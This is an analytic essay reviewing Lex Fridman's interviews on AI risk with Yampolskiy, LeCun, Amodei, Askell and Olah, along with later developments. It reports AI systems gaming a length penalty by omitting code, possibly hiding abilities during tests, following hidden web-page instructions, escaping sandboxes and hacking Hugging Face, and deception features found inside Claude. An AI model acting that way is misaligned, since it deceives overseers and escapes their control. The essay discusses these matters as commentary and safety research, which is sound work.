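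Yampolskiy readily accepted Fridman's suggestion that AGI might be decades away, since his argument does not depend on an early date. Fridman said that decades would give safety research time, but Yampolskiy did not expect the research to keep up. Later, when Fridman said that humanity had repeatedly found its way out of trouble, Yampolskiy answered that ten times the computing power makes a model better, but ten times the money would not make a group like MIRI produce ten times the safety.

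### A pause with a condition

Yampolskiy told Fridman that the condition for a pause "would be not time, but capabilities." He said developers should stop until they can explain a system's workings, predict its steps, control it, verify it and communicate with it unambiguously. If that proves impossible, the pause would become a permanent ban. Meanwhile, they could build narrow systems for problems such as protein folding and get most of the benefits.

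This is more coherent than a six-month limit, but Yampolskiy had little hope that it could be enforced. A pause in one country leaves others free to continue, and he thought cheap computing might one day let a teenager train a dangerous model in a garage. He called much regulation "safety theater" but supported it because red tape moves money from computing to lawyers.

Yampolskiy also wanted companies to carry the burden of proof, as carmakers and drug companies do. Fridman attributed the lack of such rules to the technology being new and politicians not understanding it. Yampolskiy said this scared him because Fridman was relying on the same politicians to act in time. He said forecasts on prediction markets at the time put AGI in 2026.

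Fridman asked how those markets defined AGI. Yampolskiy defined it as a system that can do anything a person can, including physical work, and no system meets that definition yet. He also said that the models of 2024 already beat the average person across common tasks. By that looser standard, the forecast had already come true when he quoted it.

### The same host with executives

Fridman told Yampolskiy that much of his own disagreement was "playing Devil's Advocate", which he did far more with Yampolskiy than with Altman or Musk. He first asked Yampolskiy for a probability. When Altman said "some chance", Fridman didn't ask for a figure, though he later asked Google's leaders for theirs. He asked Yampolskiy, "what do you think they mean when they say AGI?" and repeatedly returned to the definition. He also asked Yampolskiy for evidence of harm at least twice, but he never asked Musk for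 the crash data behind his self-driving forecast.

Part of the difference is fair, because Yampolskiy's claim was more extreme and almost the whole interview was about it, whereas the executives also had companies and products to discuss. Fridman can press an executive too, as he did in a series of questions about OpenAI's capped profit. But he spent less than a minute and a half on loss of control with Altman, who could have described what OpenAI was doing about it.

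Three months later, Fridman put those questions to Yampolskiy, asking what meetings inside the companies were like. Yampolskiy answered that he was not inside, and that the people in charge of safety seemed to be leaving. Fridman later asked, "Don't you think all those engineers are constantly worrying about this?" Yampolskiy replied that many people who had worked on AI never considered what would happen if they succeeded.

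## Yann LeCun's case against AI doom and against language models

Three months before he interviewed Yampolskiy, Fridman interviewed Yann LeCun for more than two and a half hours. The episode, number 416, came out on 7 March 2024. LeCun had also been a guest in August 2019 and in 2022. He was then a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun calls the idea that smarter machines will eliminate people "preposterous".

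LeCun argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that the AI that does reach it will be safe. The first claim supports the second, because if today's systems can't reach that level, engineers still have time to build something more controllable. If language models go further than he expects, his case for safety is weaker.

### What language models lack, according to LeCun

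A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had these only in a very primitive form or not at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that they "certainly can't plan". He argues that people usually know what they want to say before they choose the words, and that he thinks much the same thoughts in French and English, whereas a model just produces one token after another.

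LeCun also pointed out that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It therefore uses the same amount of computation on an easy question and an impossible one if the answers are equally long, whereas a person thinks longer about a harder question.

Fridman resisted this part of the argument more than any other. He suggested that word-by-word output could still be profound if the model behind it understood the world well enough. Later he said that if he had applied LeCun's reasoning three years earlier, he would never have predicted how good language models would become. This was the best challenge of the interview because it tested LeCun's intuitions against their record. LeCun answered that the models' success had vindicated self-supervised learning, a method he had long promoted, in which a system learns by filling in missing parts of its data. He acknowledged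 that the benefits of making the models bigger had been a surprise, but said that people are fooled by fluent language. His answer explains why the models work but gives little reason to trust his intuitions about their limits.

### Do errors multiply with every word?

Fridman asked why language models make things up, and LeCun gave his best-known argument against them. Every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. Suppose that chance is e, that it is the same for every token, and that an answer never recovers from a mistake. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

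(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.99^1000 chance of being correct, or about 0.004%. A better model has the same problem with longer answers. At an error rate of 0.01%, a 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of being correct, but a 100,000-token answer has only about a 0.005% chance.

LeCun himself called the assumption of independent errors "very strong". If errors cluster, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, if half the tokens are bad in 2% of answers and the other 98% contain no errors, the average error rate per token is still 1%, but 98% of answers are correct.

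LeCun's argument depends even more on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. In the long run these changes balance, and the model is on track c / (c + e) of the time. If e is 1% and c is 10%, that is about 91% of the time, whether the model writes a thousand tokens or a million. LeCun's result is the special case where c is zero.

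Fridman came close to this objection when he asked whether there might be "a kind of gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that there are so many possible prompts that some of the rest will always produce nonsense. Fridman asked twice what share of ordinary prompts would break a model, and LeCun gave no figure. LeCun had also changed the subject, since unfamiliar prompts may explain a model's first mistake but not why it can never correct one.

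The argument described a real weakness in the models of early 2024, which often failed to notice their own errors. Six months later OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the models learn to check and revise their steps. They can also use more tokens, and therefore more computation, on harder questions, which largely answers LeCun's point about fixed effort. AI systems have since written long mathematical proofs that pass a computer check, even though one uncorrected false step would make such a proof fail.

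LeCun told Fridman that over the next few years many systems would learn to plan their answers, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. He also wanted developers to use as little reinforcement learning as possible, because it needs so many attempts. Models gained the ability to plan about when he expected, but they still write one token at a time, and reinforcement learning was central to developing that ability.

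### A child's eyes and a model's reading

LeCun's other main argument concerns data. Developers in 2024 typically trained a large model on about 10^13 tokens of text. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the calculation for the child is

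16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^7 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

The child has therefore taken in about 50 times as much data through sight alone. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by watching and interacting with the world.

He had held this view for years. In his 2019 episode, *Yann LeCun*, he doubted that language could carry enough information to convey how the world works. He made the same point when he returned in 2022, saying that no machine had as much common sense as a house cat, even though a cat has only about 800 million neurons.

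Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun later agreed, but said this made text harder to learn from, because a self-supervised system finds structure through repetition, and visual input contains far more repetition than text. That is a reasonable point about learning, but it undercuts the comparison of bytes. If much of what reaches the eye is repetition, 10^15 bytes overstates how much information the child has received.

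They also disagreed about whether text implicitly contains common sense. Fridman said that if he knocked over a cup, LeCun would make fun of him, and that a model could work out from a trillion such jokes that cups fall and break. LeCun thought most of what babies learn never appears in writing because everyone already knows it. Neither man could settle this by argument. Counting bytes shows that children have a rich source of knowledge that text-only models lack, but not how much of that knowledge a model could get in other ways or how much it needs for a given task.

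### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is a system that learns a world model, an internal model of how things change and what actions will do. He said his team at Meta had tried the obvious method, training a system to produce the rest of a video from part of it, for ten years and failed. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet before it comes into view, and a system that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on such details.

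LeCun calls his own design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Researchers take a video and hide part of it. The system turns the full version and the partly hidden version into two summaries, each a list of numbers, and learns to predict the first summary from the second. The summaries can leave out whatever is unpredictable. On a windy street, the system might record that leaves are moving without tracking each leaf. It might also give every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but the summaries useless. Much of the research is about preventing this.

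Such a system can plan if it also learns what actions do, for example how the view from a car changes when the wheel turns ten degrees. It tries out sequences of actions in its internal model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s, but they wrote the equations by hand, and LeCun wants machines to learn them.

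Someone who travels from New York to Paris plans in layers, from catching a plane down to standing up from a chair. LeCun acknowledged that nobody knew how to train a machine to find those layers for itself. Fridman suggested asking a language model for ten steps, then ten more for each step. LeCun agreed that this would work, but only as far down as words can describe the action. Meta had just published a version of JEPA for video, which could recognise what people were doing and showed early signs of telling possible events from impossible ones.

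### Why LeCun does not expect a takeover

LeCun's first objection to what he calls AI doomers is that superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than as an event. He expects researchers to build something as clever as a cat or a parrot, then improve it, learning to add guardrails along the way. He said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to get all the parts of human-level AI working together. Yudkowsky's argument, though, does not depend on a sudden jump.

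LeCun also said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans, chimpanzees and wolves want status because they evolved in groups. Orangutans, he said, are mostly solitary and almost as intelligent as people, but have no such drive. Engineers would have to build that drive into a machine, and they have every reason to build obedient machines instead.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an AI that craves power, but not to the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on such a craving. Fridman did not raise that argument, but LeCun had answered it in a Facebook debate with Stuart Russell and Bengio, which the French site Parlons Futur reproduces. He wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee might protect itself on the way but would have no reason to once it had delivered the coffee. He added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very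 powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add new rules later.

The coffee answer works for short errands but is weaker for an agent that runs for months. The other answers assume that the people building the machine are careful and know which safeguards it needs. They also assume that the machine will accept new rules, which is one of the things Russell's side doubts.

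LeCun next argued that many groups would build AI, so people could send good systems after a rogue one, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". Fridman asked whether an AI so persuasive that a government could use it as a weapon would be like the atomic bomb, where it mattered who built it first. LeCun replied that a propaganda machine would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would treat it like spam. He also said that no one would stay far ahead because other teams copy advances quickly, and that they had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months.

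That may well be true of propaganda, but in other fields attack can be easier than defence. A network's defender has to find every hole, because a hacker needs only one. The plan also depends on the good systems being reliably good, so it cannot replace a solution to alignment.

LeCun compared AI to jet engines. He said engineers made them safe by refining them for decades, without a general theory of safe engines, and that better engines were also safer. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake with AI would kill everyone. The comparison holds only if people survive each failure, and Yudkowsky disputes that they would.

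### Guardrails for a machine that did not exist

LeCun conceded in this exchange that people who say language models are not controllable have a point, "and they're right." Fridman did not pursue this. LeCun was confident in a different kind of system, which he calls objective-driven AI. It would choose each answer or action by minimising an objective function, and designers would write guardrails into that function, such as obeying humans unless that would hurt other humans.

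Fridman joked that he had heard this somewhere before. The rules resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which LeCun had called impractical in 2019. Both sets of rules require someone to turn "hurt" into a quantity that a machine can compute, and a system that optimizes hard will tend to find cases where that quantity is wrong. When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun accepted that guardrails would sometimes fail and said that engineers would correct them.

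LeCun himself had described this kind of failure in his first interview. When Fridman asked about HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*, LeCun called it a case of value misalignment. If people give a machine a goal without constraints, he said, "the machine, given the power, will do stupid things" to achieve it. He thought people had long experience with the problem, because they use laws to correct human objectives. But he considered the question "a little too abstract" for 2019, since nobody had built autonomous intelligent machines.

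By 2024, LeCun's reassurance therefore applied to a design whose main parts nobody yet knew how to build, while companies were improving language models, which he considered uncontrollable. Fridman could have asked what would happen if those companies built agents out of language models, as they soon did.

### Open weights and concentrated power

LeCun told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get nearly all their digital information through AI assistants, and he argued that if a few companies on the American west coast control those assistants, they will control what everyone reads. He compared this with a country that has only one newspaper.

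The interview took place during a row over Google's Gemini, which had produced historically false images, including some of black Nazi soldiers. LeCun said no company could build an unbiased system, because people disagree about what counts as bias. He wanted companies to release their base models so others could adapt them. He mentioned a project in India to make Meta's Llama 2 work in all 22 of the country's official languages, and a former colleague who wanted to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages.

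Fridman asked how Meta could afford to give away models that cost so much to train, and asked again when LeCun's first answer left open the possibility that competitors would profit. LeCun said that Meta had to build the models anyway to serve its billions of users. He said it could earn money from advertising and from businesses, such as a pizzeria taking orders through WhatsApp, and could buy any useful application that somebody else built. Fridman's follow-up questions were good because they brought out that openness suited Meta's business as well as LeCun's principles.

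The main difficulty for LeCun's position is that he wanted both open weights and guardrails. He proposed that open models carry a minimum set of protections, which each community could extend. But anyone who can retrain a model to speak Wolof can also retrain it to ignore its protections. Fridman raised the danger of bioweapons but didn't ask about retraining. LeCun answered that studies increasingly found language models no more helpful than a search engine, and that laboratory work requires skills that written instructions can't supply. That was a fair defence of the models of early 2024, but it depends on their limits, so it has to be made again for each stronger model.

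Other interviewers have gone further into these tensions. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic questioned LeCun on stage while LeCun was still at Meta. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, Thompson was respectful but challenged possible contradictions in LeCun's views on open source and geopolitics.

The argument about power is still the strongest part of LeCun's case. It does not depend on his doubts about language models. If those doubts are wrong, the argument gets stronger, because control over a more capable system is worth more, but the argument for keeping dangerous weights private gets stronger too.

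### Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Verdon

Fridman had already interviewed several people who shared LeCun's optimism or his support for openness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told him in June 2023 that releasing models lets many outsiders find their flaws, as with other open-source software. He limited the claim to the models of the time and said that Meta would have to think much harder about releasing something close to superintelligence. He still had that reservation in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it made open.

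Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, appeared on the podcast the same month to discuss his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it he argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that expecting it to develop a will of its own and kill its makers is superstition. He also asks what observation could prove the fear wrong. It is reasonable to ask for a test, but the point about code is weak, because software can do great damage without wanting anything. During the LeCun interview, Fridman read out a post in which Andreessen said that only start-ups and open source could escape the pressures that spoil big companies' AI. LeCun agreed that several of those pressures were real.

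Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic, appeared in December 2023, soon after Forbes identified him as the person behind the anonymous account Beff Jezos. He helped to start effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology to develop as fast as possible. Like LeCun, he feared central control of AI more than AI itself, and he expected markets to favour systems that people find reliable. Buyers do abandon products that fail them, but markets are much worse at preventing harm to everyone else, which is the kind of harm at issue in a catastrophe.

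### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that within a month of announcing his departure he was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He had already used that name with Fridman as his preferred term for human-level AI. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. LeCun is its executive chairman and still teaches at New York University.

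AMI's plan is the one LeCun described in 2024. In a statement reposted as Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company says it will build world models that learn abstract summaries of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. LeCun still calls language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), a report from a conference that July. He now has a large financial stake in being right, although he held this view long before he had the company.

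Papers released in May by researchers close to LeCun supported the kind of target that JEPA systems learn to predict, but found that current models remain brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Other computer scientists have turned to world models because they see too many limits in language models, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Their interest makes LeCun less isolated than he was, but it doesn't yet show that his design works better.

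LeCun told Fridman that anyone could follow the research at Meta because the team published it. AMI appears to be less open. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names it as a leading example of secrecy in the field. A young company may have good reasons to protect its methods, and LeCun still argues publicly for openness. He did so most recently in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

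LeCun's forecast that human-level AI would take at least a decade runs to 2034, so it is too early to judge. His claim that language models cannot plan has already proved wrong for work done on a computer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without a person directing them. His doubts about physical skills, such as loading a dishwasher, have held up better, but they offer little reassurance about hacking, which doesn't require those skills. Machines have become expert at hacking and mathematics while still lacking much of what a cat knows, though he had expected them to reach a cat's level first.

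In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and that they were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the labs for test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but a machine that does damage while pursuing its assigned goal is what he called value misalignment when Fridman asked him about HAL. His answer to Russell also assumed that builders would be more careful than this.

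LeCun blames much of the alarm on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members have long worried about AI, and says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". He is harshest about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whom he called "completely deluded".

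## Dario Amodei and two Anthropic colleagues

Dario Amodei, whom LeCun calls deluded, believes AI could cause a catastrophe. He also runs Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the most capable AI in the world. He co-founded the company after about five years at OpenAI. Fridman released their interview, episode 452, on 11 November 2024. Amodei talks for about two hours and 40 minutes, according to the timestamps in the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who shapes Claude's character, follows for 95 minutes. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, then talks for almost an hour.

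### Why Amodei expected scaling to continue

Amodei's forecasts rest on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI becomes more capable when developers increase network size, data and training time together. He compared these to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one runs out. He first noticed the pattern in late 2014, while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. In early 2020 he and his colleagues published measurements of it for language, and later that year they found it in images, video and mathematics.

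Fridman asked why bigger networks should be more intelligent. Amodei guessed, in what he called "pure speculation", that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A small network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a larger one learns to write a sensible sentence, and a still larger one learns to write a sensible paragraph. If the tail thins out smoothly, each increase in size should capture a bit more of it. This would explain why models keep getting better at predicting text, but not how much scientific ability they gain as a result.

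When Fridman asked what might stop progress, Amodei named a shortage of good data, the need for a new network design, and too little computing power. He thought a data shortage was unlikely to stop progress, because models can generate data for their own training. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became better than any human at Go by playing only against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and Fridman did not raise Yudkowsky's objection that people cannot always judge an AI's answers, or LeCun's doubts about language models.

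Amodei did answer similar objections. Experts had said that models could write a sensible sentence but not a paragraph, and later that they could not reason. Each time, he said, more scale or a new method had overcome the problem. He admitted that "nothing but inductive inference" suggested the next two years would resemble the last ten.

### Powerful AI in "2026 or 2027"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he sees AI improving steadily, with no threshold. He prefers "powerful AI", and Fridman went through the definition in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is a more demanding standard than most guests set for AGI.

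When Fridman asked when powerful AI would arrive, Amodei said models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate in a year and were now approaching that of a PhD. If the trend continued, powerful AI would arrive by 2026 or 2027. He called this method "totally unscientific" and thought a mild delay was most likely. Data might run out, companies might fail to build large enough clusters of chips, or a war might cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. He could still imagine powerful AI taking a hundred years, though he found that less and less plausible.

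Amodei predicted that people would quote the dates and leave out the caveats. Fridman partly did this in the episode's opening preview, where he kept the remark about a hundred years but cut "totally unscientific" and the caveat about a mild delay.

Amodei guessed that the effects of AI passing human ability would take five or ten years to arrive. He disagreed with forecasters who expect AI to fill the world with inventions within days, because experiments, factories and laws all take time. He also rejected estimates of 50 or 100 years.

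### Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

Amodei named two dangers as perhaps the biggest. The first is misuse of AI for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks that could kill thousands or even millions. He argued that few people now have both the skill and the desire to carry out such attacks, since highly trained scientists usually have careers and reputations to lose, but that AI could give the skill to anyone who wants to carry one out.

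The second risk is autonomy, meaning that an AI system with wide responsibilities may not do what people want. As evidence, Amodei cited the everyday difficulty of correcting a model's behaviour. When developers penalised long answers, models began to leave out parts of computer programs and write a note that the rest of the code went there. He saw this as a small version of future control problems. He was still fairly confident, saying "I don't think there's any big thing we're missing", and compared the task to making aircraft, cars and drugs safe.

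Fridman did not raise Yudkowsky's point about the first critical attempt or ask for Amodei's p(doom). Amodei had told another podcaster in 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

An hour and three-quarters later, Amodei ranked the dangers differently. Fridman asked where people would find meaning once AI did most work, and Amodei replied that he worried most about "the concentration of power, the abuse of power", perhaps even more than about AI acting on its own. Anthropic's safety tests did not measure that danger, and Anthropic is one of the companies gaining the power. In his essay, Amodei had proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, which would itself concentrate power. Fridman agreed that the abuse of power could do immeasurable damage, then recommended the essay to listeners. He did not ask who should control powerful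 AI or what would restrain them.

Fridman had come closer to that question when he asked who decides on Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. Amodei described what the principles should contain but not who chooses them, and Fridman moved on to OpenAI's equivalent.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked in 2024

Anthropic addressed misuse and autonomy in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Amodei said that strict rules for harmless models would be burdensome and make the warnings look foolish, but that models were improving too fast to wait until they caused harm. Anthropic therefore made "if-then" commitments, promising to tighten its safeguards if tests showed that a danger was close.

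The procedure had three steps:

1. Anthropic tested each new model for its ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for its ability to work autonomously. By late 2024 it judged autonomy by whether a model could do parts of AI research.
2. It compared the results with thresholds it had set beforehand.
3. If a model had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not yet show that it was far enough below one, the company had to apply the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level is a set of measures against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

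Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

| Level | Trigger, as Amodei described it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **ASL-1** | The model clearly poses no such risk. A chess program is an example. | None needed. |
| **ASL-2** | The models of 2024, which could not copy themselves unaided and added little of use to what a weapon-maker could find on Google. | Training to refuse dangerous requests, and protection against opportunistic theft. |
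| **ASL-3** | The model would make groups without a state's resources more capable of such attacks. | Security against theft by such groups, and filters on the most dangerous subjects. |
| **ASL-4** | The model would help even a knowledgeable state, become the main source of the danger, or speed up AI research. | Undefined, but with checks that do not rely on what the model says. |
| **ASL-5** | The model could exceed humanity at these tasks. | Undefined. |

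At ASL-4, Amodei said, a model might be clever enough to hide its abilities during tests, so Anthropic would need to examine its internal workings. Fridman said he hoped the model would have no access to the inspection techniques. Amodei agreed that researchers should keep those techniques separate from training, because a model trained against them could learn to defeat them.

Amodei defended Anthropic's decision not to specify ASL-4 until a model reached ASL-3. But in its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Fridman did not mention the change.

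Fridman also missed a more serious problem. Amodei said the tests needed enough of a buffer to catch a danger before it arrived. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin it had promised. Its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, which was probably right for the models of 2024. But the whole policy depended on those tests, so Fridman should have asked about them.

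### The race to the top

Amodei said Anthropic's strategy was to start a "race to the top". The company adopts a safer practice, the practice attracts employees and customers, and competitors copy it because they don't want to look irresponsible. For example, Anthropic paid for Olah's research for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and other companies then set up similar teams. Amodei repeated the argument some months later at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said competitors had copied the RSP within months and Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well".

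He explained his departure from OpenAI in the same way. He denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its move into commercial products. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave and "do a clean experiment". He did not tell Fridman what the disagreements were. In June 2026 he was blunter with Bloomberg's Emily Chang and spoke of distrust and dishonesty, according to a summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

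Fridman never directly asked why a company that fears a catastrophe should build the technology that might cause one. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which requires Anthropic to do well because competitors will copy only a successful company. But a strong new competitor also pushes the others to develop AI faster. Amodei said that fear of falling behind pushes reluctant banks and governments to adopt AI, and AI companies presumably feel the same fear.

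The tension was clearest when they discussed a new feature that let Claude operate a computer by reading screenshots and choosing where to click. It made mistakes, and Anthropic had warned users not to leave it running unattended. Fridman said it could do a lot of damage, and asked about web pages with hidden instructions for the model and about confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Amodei defended the release much as Altman had defended OpenAI's, saying it was better to learn while the model was weak. He expected an ASL-4 model to be able to break out of any ordinary sandbox, so he would rather build a trustworthy model than contain a bad one. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 supports his doubts about sandboxes.

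Fridman asked good technical questions, but he asked Amodei far less about money than he had asked Altman. He did not ask about Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, or about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei said checked the company's compliance with the RSP. He introduced the subject of competitors by asking what it takes to win. Lex Fridman Podcast *#452* lists a seller of AI tools among its sponsors. Its chapter on "Criticism of Claude" lasts almost 13 minutes and covers complaints from users who find Claude preachy or think it has become less clever. Fridman could have used some of that time to ask whether Anthropic would stop if its policy required it to while its competitors carried on.

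### The vetoed California bill

Fridman asked about the pros and cons of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. The governor had vetoed it that September. Amodei said Anthropic had felt "quite positively" about the final version, whose main ideas resembled the RSP's. He said Anthropic's good intentions were not enough, because if three companies out of five are careful, the other two can still cause a disaster. He did not think the public could trust companies to keep voluntary promises, though he liked to think Anthropic would.

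He dismissed most of the arguments against the bill as nonsense, including the claim that it would drive companies out of California, since it covered any company doing business there. He took more seriously the argument that a badly designed law can expand in unintended ways. If companies had to hire ten lawyers to test clearly harmless models, he said, people would conclude that the risks were invented and turn permanently against regulation.

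Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill. That July, it asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before a catastrophe and to drop plans for a new state agency. Those changes may have improved the bill's chances. Fridman did not ask what the changes were, and he agreed with Amodei's call for "surgical" regulation.

Amodei said he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of 2025. That year, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both require the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But Anthropic (2026) reported in February that safety discussions had gained little traction in the federal government.

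### Askell on shaping a model's character

In her part of the episode, Askell explains methods that a short interview would have to skip. She wants Claude to behave as a good person would if they talked to millions of people with different values. She compared this to being a traveller who earns respect almost everywhere without simply adopting local opinions.

To train a trait, Anthropic has Claude write questions that would bring it out, answer them, and rank the answers by how well they show the trait. Those rankings then guide further training. The method is a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is better. Askell warned that the principles do not fully describe what Anthropic wants. Telling a model not to do something might work 40% of the time, while telling it to "never ever" do it might reach the 80% Anthropic was aiming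 for.

Every correction to Claude's behavior also has a drawback. Claude gave in too easily when users wrongly accused it of a mistake. If Anthropic trained it to stand firm, it would sometimes defend a real mistake to a user who knew better, which Askell thought people would find more annoying. She therefore chooses which kinds of error to accept, since she does not expect to remove them all.

Askell applied the same reasoning to alignment, where she aimed for models "good enough that we can iterate and continue to improve things". Fridman said he was also a big fan of the empirical approach. It makes sense only if early failures are survivable, which Askell partly recognised. When discussing how often people should fail, she said the right rate depends on how much harm failure does, and that people underestimate how bad irrecoverable failures are.

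Anthropic has since relied more heavily on this work. In a later essay excerpted by Lockwood, Amodei wrote that training at the level of character "is surprisingly powerful and generalizes well". His goal for 2026 was that Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution.

### Olah on reading a network

Like Soares, Olah compared a neural network to an organism that developers grow. Researchers in his field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out from a network's numbers what methods the network uses.

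Olah started with an image-recognition network from 2015 that has about 10,000 neurons. One neuron responded to cars, and his team traced its connections to neurons that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies. The car neuron responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah calls such meaningful units "features" and a set of connected features a "circuit."

Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. Olah's explanation is that a network stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and packs in more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other. If any two directions may overlap slightly, with a cosine of up to ε, a standard argument guarantees room for at least about

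e^(nε²/4)

directions. With 1,000 neurons and an overlap of 0.2, that is e^10, or about 22,000. With 2,000 neurons it is about 485 million. The packing, which Olah calls superposition, works because few concepts are active at once. A sentence about Italy is usually not also about Japan.

To separate the concepts again, his team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each pattern of activity with a few features from a much longer list. The team tried this first on a tiny language model and in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. When researchers activated a feature that responded to insecure code, Claude wrote code with security flaws, and when they activated one linked to deception, it began to lie. Another feature responded both to software backdoors and to pictures of devices with hidden cameras.

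Fridman asked what Olah's work had shown about detecting lies. Olah said it was "early days". A feature that makes Claude lie when researchers turn it up is not necessarily active every time Claude deceives someone. Olah compared his tools to a telescope that still showed only a small fraction of the stars. He was also wary of having AI interpret other AI, because an unsafe model might mislead the people relying on it.

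Amodei's plan for ASL-4 depended partly on this research. Fridman interviewed both men on the same episode, but he did not ask Olah whether the research would be ready in time.

### How Amodei's forecasts turned out

Amodei said he would not be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the preparations for this step. Amodei's timing was right, but Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not yet determined that Opus 4 required them.

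Amodei also recalled telling the US Senate in 2023 that serious biological risks might arrive within two to three years. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, because a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The forecast was reasonable but remains unconfirmed.

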